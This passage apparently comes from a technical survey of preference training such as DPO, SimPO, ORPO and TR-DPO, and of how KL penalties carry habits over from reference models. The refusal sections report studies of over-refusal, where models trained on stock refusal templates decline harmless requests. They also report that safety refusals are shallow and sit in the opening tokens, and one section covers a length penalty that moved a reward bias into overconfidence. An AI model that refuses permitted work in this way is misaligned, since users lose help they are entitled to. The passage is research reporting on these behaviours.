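Across three random seeds, SD-DPO averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. It beat standard DPO at all three learning rates tested, by 3.8, 3.2 and 1.5 points. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, gained 1.1 points over the model before DPO. Length therefore seems to explain some of the problem but not most of it.

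Yamamoto and Kawahara provide only weak evidence that reversing the pairs causes the gain. They report that accuracy drops from 59.2% to 55.8% when they remove the reversed pairs, but they ran that test at a higher learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.6%. At the same learning rate, the difference is 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

On AToKE, overall accuracy was 88.5% before DPO, 73.8% after standard DPO and 98.2% after SD-DPO. Standard DPO reduced accuracy on new facts from 89.2% to 62.0%, while SD-DPO raised it to 98.7%. These figures come from a single seed, but two other base models showed the same ordering.

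Together, the results show that a consistent difference in style can do serious damage when it outweighs the difference in content. SD-DPO can still change the reference model's style. Before DPO, the model gave answers without its reasoning, but after SD-DPO on QuALITY it explained itself first, in about 200 words. The cancellation holds only for the average gradient at the first step, and only if all pairs share the same style difference. With too much training, SD-DPO also produced endless repetition in 14% of responses.

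### Training on ties

Developers can also dilute a style preference by adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in style and picking the "chosen" one at random. Moya and colleagues propose this method, called tie training, which leaves the standard DPO loss unchanged.

In the emoji example, suppose 100 pairs differ in emoji use and split 60 to 40. Adding 100 ties makes the split 110 to 90. At β = 0.1, the optimal emoji rate then falls from 86% to 45%. Adding more ties brings it closer to the reference model's rate of 10%, but never below it, because ties weaken only the effect of the preference data.

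Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with quality in the training data. Standard DPO and tie training both reached 92% accuracy on data like the training set. When the correlation was reversed, standard DPO fell to 64% and tie training to 87%. The test is well controlled, but it measures how a model chooses between hotels and provides little evidence about how it writes.

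Finding ties in real data is harder, because someone has to judge which responses are equally good. In the comments on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the method, one commenter accepts that ties can't correct errors in the best available measure of quality and can only reduce reliance on cruder signals. To reduce the burden of training on many ties, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects those that most affect the model's reliance on spurious features. SD-DPO's style-only pairs are also ties, but a judge model finds them in existing data, and the method labels them to cancel the style signal rather than at random.

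### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Reducing one habit can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) and a reward penalty proportional to response length. The strongest length penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

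They conclude that training favoured confidence instead of length once length was penalised. The experiment shows that the length penalty caused the change, but shorter answers may also have been less accurate because they left less room for recall or reasoning. A 0.04 rise in confidence seems too small to account for a 15-point loss of accuracy.

They prove that the same reward, correction and β can lead to four different outcomes with four different reference models. The correction may succeed cleanly, succeed while shifting another habit, shift another habit without improving quality, or make quality worse with no such shift. Every score computed on a fixed set of test responses is identical in all four cases, even if the test uses the true reward.

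A simple case explains why. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference model and the reward is linear in both. If developers subtract λ from the reward per unit of length, the optimal policy's average confidence changes by

−(λ/β) × (covariance of length and confidence under the reference model).

The policy inherits correlations between the reference model's habits as well as the habits themselves. For example, if the reference model's long answers are usually hedged, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and a length penalty makes the policy more confident. The penalty has the opposite effect if the long answers are usually confident.

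The proof uses specially constructed examples, so it doesn't show how often each outcome occurs in practice, but real models do have such correlations. Eight models gave 14,375 responses to people describing conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections for reward bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

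### Social bias

Language models acquire stereotypes from their pretraining text before preference training, so social bias seems a natural example of inheritance. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) tried to reduce such bias in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no earlier RLHF. They compared PPO, GRPO and the IPO variant of DPO on tests of toxic text and stereotyped answers. All three methods improved on the starting model, and GRPO did best.

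IPO's gains levelled off early. Reddy and colleagues blame its fixed dataset, which gives the model no chance to learn from its own responses. Another possible reason is IPO's fixed target for the margin. Reddy and colleagues don't vary the reference model or regularisation strength, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiments do show that preference training can reduce inherited social bias when the reward specifically targets it. How much bias the KL penalty preserves when the reward doesn't target it has not been measured.

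### How much comes from the reference model

Even in the idealised example, no single percentage divides a habit between the reference model and the data. With a reference rate of 10%, the 60/40 preference produces an emoji rate of 86% at β = 0.1. Crediting the reference model with only 10 of those 86 points would be misleading, because the same preference produces a rate of 37% when the reference rate is 1%. The contributions add up only in log-odds, where the 10% reference rate contributes −2.2 and the data contribute 4.05.

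In the Dolci experiments, the evidence indicates that nearly all of the increase in formatting during DPO came from the preference data, while the formatting present before DPO came from the supervised model used as the reference. Nearly all of the general sycophancy measured in the same experiments was already present in the reference model. The studies of length suggest that the data and the loss cause responses to grow longer during training, but they don't measure how much of the length is inherited from the reference model. The evidence on social bias isn't enough to separate inherited bias from bias added during training.

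A policy that receives no signal against an existing habit would probably keep much of it even without the KL penalty, so the penalty may not be what preserved the habit. To measure the penalty's contribution, researchers would need to train the same starting policy with two reference models that differ in style, on both the original data and a style-balanced version. Lamparth and colleagues already recommend testing every bias correction with at least two reference models from different families.

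## Refusals, disclaimers and stock safety phrases

Chat models often use stock phrases when a request sounds risky. They open with "I cannot" or "I apologize", attach a warning to a harmless answer, or hedge something they could have stated plainly. Safety boilerplate is wording like this that a model repeats across many prompts regardless of their details. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they share words with harmful ones, as in "How do I blow up a balloon?"

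KL regularisation can make a policy too cautious or leave its caution fragile, depending on the reference model. If the reference model is cautious, the policy can inherit its stock phrases wherever responses with and without them earn equal rewards, as in the 90% disclaimer example. If the reference model was never trained to refuse, the policy can learn to decline harmful requests in its first few words while changing little otherwise, which leaves its refusals fragile.

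### Where in the response the change lies

Since the KL divergence adds up token by token, researchers can plot where in a response two models differ. At position k they give both models the same prompt x and the same first k − 1 tokens, and calculate

KL( trained(next token | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ original(next token | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ).

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the per-token KL divergence between two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a chat version of Gemma-7B, and their pretrained base models. On 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones. When the chat models wrote their own responses to these instructions, Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of them, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

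The first few words of a refusal strongly affect whether the rest of the response is harmful. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues. Relying on the opening words is a weakness, because when an aligned model doesn't open with a refusal, its response tends to continue much as the base model's would.

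A KL penalty favours making a model refuse by changing only the opening of its response. If a base model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, always with the same stock opening, then a policy that always uses that opening and otherwise copies the base model never complies. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, all of it from the opening. This is the lowest divergence possible for a policy that never complies.

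But the same profile would probably appear without a penalty. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write training examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. In RLHF, the policy trains on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful start to learn from. The KL penalty averages over the same responses, so it also has almost no effect on how the policy continues after a harmful start.

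The exact optimum could change the later tokens greatly. If the reference model turns back to a refusal after 1% of harmful starts, and turning back earns 1 more in reward, the best policy at β = 0.1 turns back 99.6% of the time. Lack of training on harmful starts therefore explains why the base model's behaviour survives better than the penalty does. The comparison with a pretrained model also covers every later stage of training, whereas the RLHF penalty usually applies to divergence from the SFT model.

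Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a similar profile without any training. They compared a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a frozen copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt, using 500 harmful examples. The divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 response tokens and decayed after position 30. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly". Much of this early concentration therefore seems to arise because the opening tokens settle whether the model complies, whatever method made it more cautious.

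### DPO, augmented data and reasoning

The training method still affects how far into a response the model diverges from the original. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on pairs of safe and harmful responses. With DPO, the models diverged mainly in the first few tokens. Supervised training on augmented data produced a larger divergence, spread more evenly over the response. Unlike ordinary data, the augmented examples contained the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal, which trained the models to refuse even after starting to comply.

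When a response began with harmful text, the DPO model gave the refusal text even less probability than the original model did, so its refusals of harmful requests remained shallow. DPO also raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest, which tests for refusal of harmless requests, from 40.9% to 45.6%, while supervised training left it at 39.6%.

Augmented data and direct training on refusals are the more likely causes of the deeper change, and the evidence doesn't support blaming DPO's reference model. Zhao and colleagues also tested a method that combines weighted supervised training on refusals with a loss that pushes harmful responses below their reference probability. Its divergence was even larger, although it also uses a reference model and the same β of 0.5.

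In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a much deeper change in models that reason before answering. They first fine-tuned each model on 100 examples of reasoning about harmful requests, then ran GRPO with separate rewards for recognising the risk, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering useful alternatives. The divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but remained low on general prompts.

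This training used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 for models of up to 14 billion parameters and 0.01 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. By the log-odds identity, a coefficient of 0.001 lets a reward lead of 0.01 add 10 to a response's log-odds, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figure. A penalty this small leaves room for deep changes. Sun and colleagues didn't test a larger one, so we can't tell from their result whether an ordinary β would have kept the change shallow. The rewards for the reasoning itself are enough to explain the depth, because they apply to text well beyond the opening.

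### Refusal templates in the training data

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether stock refusal phrases themselves cause over-refusal. They split each safety response into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the responses to the harmful requests.

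The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each cell shows results on two test sets, which are XSTest-Safe and OKTest for harmless requests and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct for harmful ones. Partial refusals and overcautious answers to harmless requests count as refusals.

| Safety responses in training | Llama: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
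|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 61%, 59% | 2%, 2% | 51%, 45% | 1%, 0% |
| Statement only | 52%, 56% | 3%, 2% | 44%, 47% | 5%, 1% |
| Rationale only | 29%, 40% | 2%, 6% | 25%, 23% | 4%, 6% |

Removing the statement and keeping the rationale cut false refusals by about a third to a half. It also made the models slightly less safe, most visibly on MaliciousInstruct. On four harder sets of adversarial prompts, the rationale-only models did about as well as those trained on both parts, with average failure rates of 20% versus 21% for Llama and 15% versus 16% for Mistral.

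Moving the boilerplate statement from the beginning of the response to the end, while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original, lowered Llama's false-refusal rate on XSTest-Safe from 61% to 40%. Rationales that named the requested action, rather than referring to "this type of query", lowered the rate to 20%. Kim and Kim conclude that a boilerplate statement trains the model to react to risky-sounding words. When the responses to all harmful requests use the same few words, the model can learn to produce them without identifying what is wrong with any particular request.

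This training shows how a reference model can become overcautious, although it was purely supervised and used no KL penalty. Safety examples made up only a fifth of the data, yet the template version led Llama to refuse most of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. If developers used such a model as the reference for preference training, the KL penalty would favour keeping those refusals.

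### Similar prompts and refusal margins

Two other papers from 2026 attribute over-refusal to the way training on one prompt affects a model's responses to others. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic requests. As refusals of toxic prompts rose, refusals of harmless prompts that looked toxic also rose, to over 20%. Partway through training, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10%.

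Lu and colleagues then used the similarity of two prompts' gradients to estimate how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the first token of the response to the other. The gradients of toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes were highly similar throughout, and fine-tuning barely changed this. They therefore attribute the problem to the base model, which has learned from pretraining to treat the two kinds of prompt alike. To address this, they add a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds apart.

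Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why over-refusal persists even when the training data include harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. For each such prompt they define a refusal margin,

ln p(refusal | x) − ln p(helpful answer | x),

and prove that a small training step on harmful examples can increase it. This happens when the step resembles a step toward refusing the harmless prompt more than a step toward answering it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful examples lay mostly in a few shared directions and met this description on average. Updates from many harmful examples therefore add up, while the more scattered updates from harmless lookalikes do not.

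Both accounts concern supervised training, so they show that over-refusal can arise without a KL penalty. They offer alternative explanations of its origin, but a later penalty could still help preserve it.

Sun and colleagues provide a case in which the original model can't have been the source. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused few harmless requests before safety training and many afterwards:

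| Model | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | FalseReject refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7 |
| Trained without harmless lookalikes | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0 |
| Trained with harmless lookalikes | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1 |

Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with rewards for answering them, removed more than half of the false refusals but lowered the safety score by three points. A stronger KL penalty toward the original model would have countered over-refusal here, because that model rarely refused anything. The penalty can make a policy more or less cautious, depending on the reference model.

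### How strong is the case against the penalty?

Suppose a cautious reference model refuses a particular harmless request 99.9% of the time, which is 6.9 in log-odds. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy will usually answer only if the answer's reward exceeds the refusal's by more than 0.69. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means about two thirds of labellers prefer the answer, so a clear preference for answering is enough to overcome the refusal. The refusal survives if labellers are nearly split, or if the reward model was never trained on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and scores the refusal as highly as the answer.

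An average refusal rate can't replace this calculation. A model that refuses 60% of a test set may refuse some prompts nearly always and others almost never, and the penalty has a much stronger effect on the prompts it nearly always refuses. Kim and Kim generated each response by always choosing the most probable token, so their rates don't show how probable a refusal was on each prompt.

The claim that the KL penalty preserves safety boilerplate is an inference from theory, because none of the refusal experiments described so far tests it directly. A direct test would vary β or swap only the reference model, and then count refusals and disclaimers. Zhao and colleagues used one value of β, Sun and colleagues set one coefficient for each range of model sizes, and Kim and Kim used no KL penalty. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can sharply reduce refusals even when the training pairs are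 chosen to encourage them, so having a reference model in the loss doesn't guarantee that refusals are preserved.

Fu and colleagues come closest to varying the reference. In their method, the policy writes a response and is trained to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that is given a safety instruction for harmful requests and a helpfulness instruction for harmless ones. They tried three safety instructions, which turned between 9% and 78% of the frozen model's unsafe responses into safe ones. In each of three models, policies trained with more effective instructions were less harmful, with no matching rise in over-refusal.

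Training a model to match a cautious frozen model can therefore transfer its caution, including its refusals. But this method trains on the KL term alone, with no reward, so the experiment doesn't show how many refusals would remain under an ordinary KL penalty and a reward that favours answering. It also used only three instructions, and for any single model, three results would be perfectly ordered by chance one time in six.

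### The cost of removing undesirable outputs

An unaligned reference model can also leave the trained policy with a small probability of very bad responses. The best KL-penalised policy makes low-reward responses rarer, but never removes one that the reference model could produce. Lowering their probability past this optimum reduces the average return (the average reward minus the KL penalty). Without a penalty, moving probability from bad responses to better ones can only raise the average reward.

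This forced cost is usually small. If the optimum gives bad responses a total probability b, removing them and scaling up the rest lowers the return by

−β · ln(1 − b).

At β = 2 and b = 1%, that is 0.02. The average reward rises, so the loss comes entirely from the larger KL divergence. A much larger trade-off must come from imprecise training that damages good responses along with the bad.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, measured the trade-off in practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy samples it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward responses that the policy might still give, then trains the policy to make them less likely.

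In a toy experiment without a KL penalty, a small GPT-2 model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the total probability of swear words could be calculated exactly. Ordinary methods reduced that probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward.

With a KL penalty, the researchers found a trade-off between return and safety. They trained a 135-million-parameter model at β = 0.2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at β = 2, then counted the responses that the reward model scored below a very low threshold. RePULSe achieved better combinations of return and safety than the ordinary methods, particularly when bad responses were already rare. Putting too much weight on suppressing bad responses still reduced the average return, which fits the idea that much of the trade-off in practice comes from poorly targeted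 training.

RePULSe needs about twice the computation per update, so the comparison gave it half as many updates. Zhao and colleagues chose large values of β partly so that training could get close to its optimum with limited computation. At smaller values, RePULSe did worse than ordinary methods given twice as many updates, although it could still beat them with equal updates. Zhao and colleagues counted low scores rather than refusals, so the results don't show whether the safer policies also refused harmless requests more often.

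## Weakening, updating or removing the reference model

If a reference model passes on unwanted habits, developers can lower β, scale down the reference term, add or substitute another reference model, update the reference during training, or drop it from the loss. The table compares these changes using the medical example, in which the reference model opens with a disclaimer 90% of the time, and gives the best policy's disclaimer rate under each.

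| Change, starting from β = 0.1 | Equal rewards | Direct answer leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 55% |
| Halve β | 90% | 14% |
| Make the trained policy the new reference once, and train again | 90% | 14% |
| Halve the reference model's log-odds | 75% | 29% |
| Add a second reference with a 10% disclaimer rate, equally weighted | 50% | 12% |
| Remove the reference | 50% | 12% |

Lowering β and updating the reference both strengthen the reward's effect but leave the original reference model's odds unchanged. When rewards are equal, only the last three changes reduce the disclaimer rate. The last row treats each kind of answer as a single response, but when the policy can produce any text, removing the reference also removes what keeps the policy away from gibberish, as Xiao and colleagues found with OPT-1.3B.

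### Lowering β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models at five values of β. They trained on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, chose checkpoints by validation loss, and used each SFT model as its own reference. They scored the models by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and measured how accurately the policy itself ranked held-out pairs.

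| β | Mistral-7B score | Mistral-7B ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B score | Tulu-2-7B ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used for Zephyr and Tulu 2. Ranking accuracy kept rising after the scores had begun to fall. This fits the formula for the exact optimum, in which dividing β by ten lets the same preference overcome a reference log-ratio ten times as large.

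The rise in ranking accuracy doesn't mean the models learned the preferences better. The implicit reward, which measures how far the policy has moved relative to the reference, ranked 77.3% of pairs correctly for Tulu at β = 0.1 and 75.0% at β = 0.005. The policy moved in the right direction for about as many pairs at both values, but at β = 0.005 it moved far enough to reverse more of the reference model's rankings.

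Part of that movement was harmful. With a smaller β, more tokens had large changes in probability, and the end-of-response token lost more probability than any other common token, so outputs grew longer. Liu and colleagues point out that a change of −10 in a token's log-probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely, and that a constraint on whole responses does little to prevent such large changes.

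The evidence for a smaller β is reasonably good for these two models, but the exact optimum is uncertain. Mistral's dip at β = 0.05 suggests that single runs vary by close to a point. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also peaked at 0.02, where it scored only 5.89, up from 4.82 before DPO.

Since the best β varies, some methods set it automatically. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch according to the reward differences between its chosen and rejected responses. Ada-DPO uses a separate scaling parameter for each pair, so that clear preferences get more weight than ambiguous ones. Under a per-batch rule, how strongly a pair is regularised depends partly on the other pairs in its batch. Neither method changes the reference log-ratio, so a perfectly tied pair still pulls the policy toward the reference model's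 odds.

### Scaling the reference term

Chen and colleagues, who measured DPO's ranking accuracy, also experimented with a version of the loss that multiplies the reference log-ratio c by a factor γ:

loss = −ln σ( β · (m + γc) ).

The optimal policy is proportional to ref(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), where γ controls the influence of the reference model. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference. If the reference model favours one of two equally rewarded responses by 9:1, setting γ to 0.5 reduces those odds to 3:1. Slocum and colleagues get the same result by splitting the KL penalty into two terms.

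The factor γ also changes which pairs dominate early training. The policy starts with m = −c, so a pair's initial gradient weight is σ(β(1 − γ)c). At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a pair the reference model ranks wrongly by 50 nats starts with a weight of 0.92, and one it ranks correctly by 50 nats starts at 0.08. Under ordinary DPO, both start at 0.5. The clipping method HyPO in effect sets γ to zero only for the wrongly ranked pairs.

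As Chen and colleagues found, ranking accuracy and win rate can come apart. Results at γ = 0 from Liu and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained Mistral-7B with no reference and nothing in its place:

| Loss | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average output length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Reference that never sees the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

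The policy without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly, but its answers were twice as long and scored lower. Liu and colleagues prove that the reference-free loss corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, and suggest that it needs a large β because high entropy prevents degeneration. With a large β, training also hardly widens the margin once the policy ranks a pair correctly. At β = 100, a pair's weight falls below 1% once the policy favours the chosen response by 0.05 nats.

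The loss in the last row uses the SFT model's probability of the response, computed without the prompt. This reference still reflects which texts are fluent and how long they usually run, but not how the SFT model would answer a particular question. It brought the response length almost back to DPO's level, which suggests that much of the reference model's stabilising effect comes from general knowledge of text.

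### Choosing a different reference model

DPO's loss works with any reference model that can assign probabilities to the responses, not only a copy of the starting policy. Liu and colleagues kept the two starting policies and substituted stronger references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. These are the best results across values of β:

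| Reference model | Score when training Mistral-7B | Score when training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

"Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization" concludes that a stronger reference model helps only if it is compatible with the policy, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral-7B gained four points from a reference built on the same base model. With that same reference, Tulu scored lower after DPO than before it, and it produced degenerate text when β was 0.1 or less.

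The large gain for Mistral may come mostly from imitating the reference model. The trained policy came within 0.3 points of the reference model's score but never exceeded it. At β = 10, where the preferences should hardly shift the optimum away from the reference, the policy still scored 18.74. When the reference is a different model from the initial policy, the implicit rewards are not zero at the start of training, and the loss pushes the policy until it favours each chosen response at least slightly more than the reference does. At a large β, the loss stops pushing at that point, so the policy ends up with roughly the reference model's margins wherever its own were lower.

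"Compatibility" is also a loose explanation for results from four combinations. Tulu descends from Llama 2, which has a different tokenizer from Llama 3, and its 0.7-point gain over using itself as the reference could be noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks a good way to measure similarity between models for this purpose.

Another option is to penalise divergence from several references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. If each reference i has a weight αᵢ and the weights add up to one, the optimal policy is the usual one with the single reference replaced by

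ref₁(y)^α₁ · ref₂(y)^α₂ · … , scaled to sum to one.

This is a weighted geometric mean, so the policy inherits the weighted average of the references' log-odds. A second reference that seldom uses disclaimers can therefore offset one that nearly always does. But a response with zero probability under any one reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy, and near-zero probabilities have a similar effect. If one reference gives a kind of answer half the time and the other gives it once in a million, equal weights produce a share of about 0.1%, assuming the two models otherwise write alike.

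With forward KL penalties, the combined reference is the ordinary average, and the same answer would have a share of 25%. The forward direction would therefore suit developers who want to add abilities from several models, while the usual direction would suit those who want each reference to be able to rule out a response. The paper is purely theoretical, so how well either direction works on language models remains to be tested.

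### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference model follow the policy. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), keeps the DPO loss and updates the reference in one of two ways. A soft update averages the two models' parameters after every training step:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

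A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Some reinforcement learning runs for reasoning models also reset the reference.

A hard update resets implicit rewards to zero, so every pair's weight returns to 0.5. For example, if β = 0.1 and the original reference ranks a pair wrongly by 50 nats, the weight under a fixed reference falls to 0.0067 by the time the ranking reverses. If the reference instead resets whenever the policy gains 10 nats, the weight never falls below 0.27, and the ranking reverses after five such gains. However, the weights of correctly ranked pairs also return to 0.5, and nothing in the loss then limits the total distance from the SFT model. With soft updates at α = 0.6, the SFT model's share of the reference falls to about 1% within five steps.

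The stated aim of TR-DPO is to prevent over-optimisation, in which quality falls as the policy moves away from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that once chosen responses start losing probability, the flattening of DPO's loss makes the decline hard to reverse. In a toy model trained on one pair, DPO moved probability to sequences absent from the training data, while both versions of TR-DPO raised the probability of the chosen sequence.

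On Llama-3-8B, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32, the gains were large for a model that had only had SFT and smaller for the Instruct model:

| Method | Base + SFT: AlpacaEval 2 | Base + SFT: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, so some of the difference may reflect other training details. The nine-point gap is probably too large for those details to explain fully. The 2024 preprint of the same paper lists a lower DPO score of 15.9 for the first column.

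The results on smaller Pythia models are less consistent. Across three model sizes, two datasets and both kinds of update, TR-DPO won more often than it lost against DPO in eight of twelve settings. One of these wins is hard to attribute to updating. With a batch size of 128, a pass through the summarisation data takes about 573 steps, so at τ = 512 the reference changed only once, about 60 steps before the end. The smallest model trained this way won 237 of 500 comparisons and lost 210. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five, although Gorbatovski and colleagues call it significant.

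Updating the reference model too often can badly hurt performance, and a setting that works on one model can fail on another. On the same summarisation task, a soft update with α = 0.8 lost 75% of comparisons and won 19%. For dialogue, a hard update every 64 steps lost 51% and won 30%. On Llama, however, the best interval was 32 steps, and training became unstable only below 16 steps or at α = 0.9.

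In theory, repeated rounds that each reach their optimum have the same effect as a smaller β. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by varying β for both DPO and TR-DPO on the smallest Pythia model. They measured the KL divergence from the SFT model and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and harmlessness. The two methods did equally well near the SFT model, but further away DPO's ratings fell earlier and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. At the same divergence, TR-DPO also left both chosen and rejected responses with higher probabilities, so less probability had moved to other text. Since the optima are the same, TR-DPO's advantage seems to come from the path training takes.

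### SimPO

Removing the reference saves the memory and computation needed to run a second model, but the results at γ = 0 suggest that something has to take its place. Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO (simple preference optimisation) in 2024. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and its loss includes a target margin:

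loss = −ln σ( β · ( ln π(w)/|w| − ln π(l)/|l| ) − margin ),

where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the two responses in tokens.

In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-ratio cancels most of the difference in total log-probability between long and short responses. SimPO, which has no reference model, does this by dividing each response's log-probability by its length.

SimPO also uses the same loss threshold for correct ranking on every pair. DPO's threshold varies between pairs, which makes its loss a poor guide to rankings. With a margin of 1 in SimPO, the policy gives the chosen response the higher average log-probability exactly when the loss is below 1.31.

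The target margin pushes the policy further, because the loss requires a larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it does not replace the restraint of a KL penalty. At β = 2 and a margin of 1, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.73 when the two responses have equal average log-probabilities per token, and it falls to 0.5 only when the chosen response leads by 0.5 nats per token. No term measures the distance from the starting model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore describes SimPO as DPO with a constant reference, length normalisation and a target margin, and warns that developers can never safely train it to convergence. Low learning rates and short training have to limit how far the policy moves.

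The two settings are also hard to choose. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces them with a single parameter, which it computes as a quantile of the prior distribution of reward gaps. α-DPO brings the reference model back by making the margin depend on how much the policy differs from it. According to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), α-DPO is meant to combine the advantages of DPO and SimPO and reduce sensitivity to their settings.

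Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO outperformed DPO, but the advantage doesn't always hold on other data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with both methods on pairs written by two small Qwen models. After a search over dataset size, learning rate, β and margin, SimPO averaged 62.4 across eleven benchmarks and DPO 63.4. The largest difference was on AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1. SimPO did slightly better on several other tests, including coding.

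### ORPO

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) replaces the reference with supervised training on the chosen response. Its loss, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets beside SimPO's, has two parts:

loss = −ln p(w) − λ · ln σ( ln( p(w) / (1 − p(w)) ) − ln( p(l) / (1 − p(l)) ) ).

Here p is the response's length-adjusted probability, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, so developers can apply ORPO to a pretrained model without a separate SFT stage.

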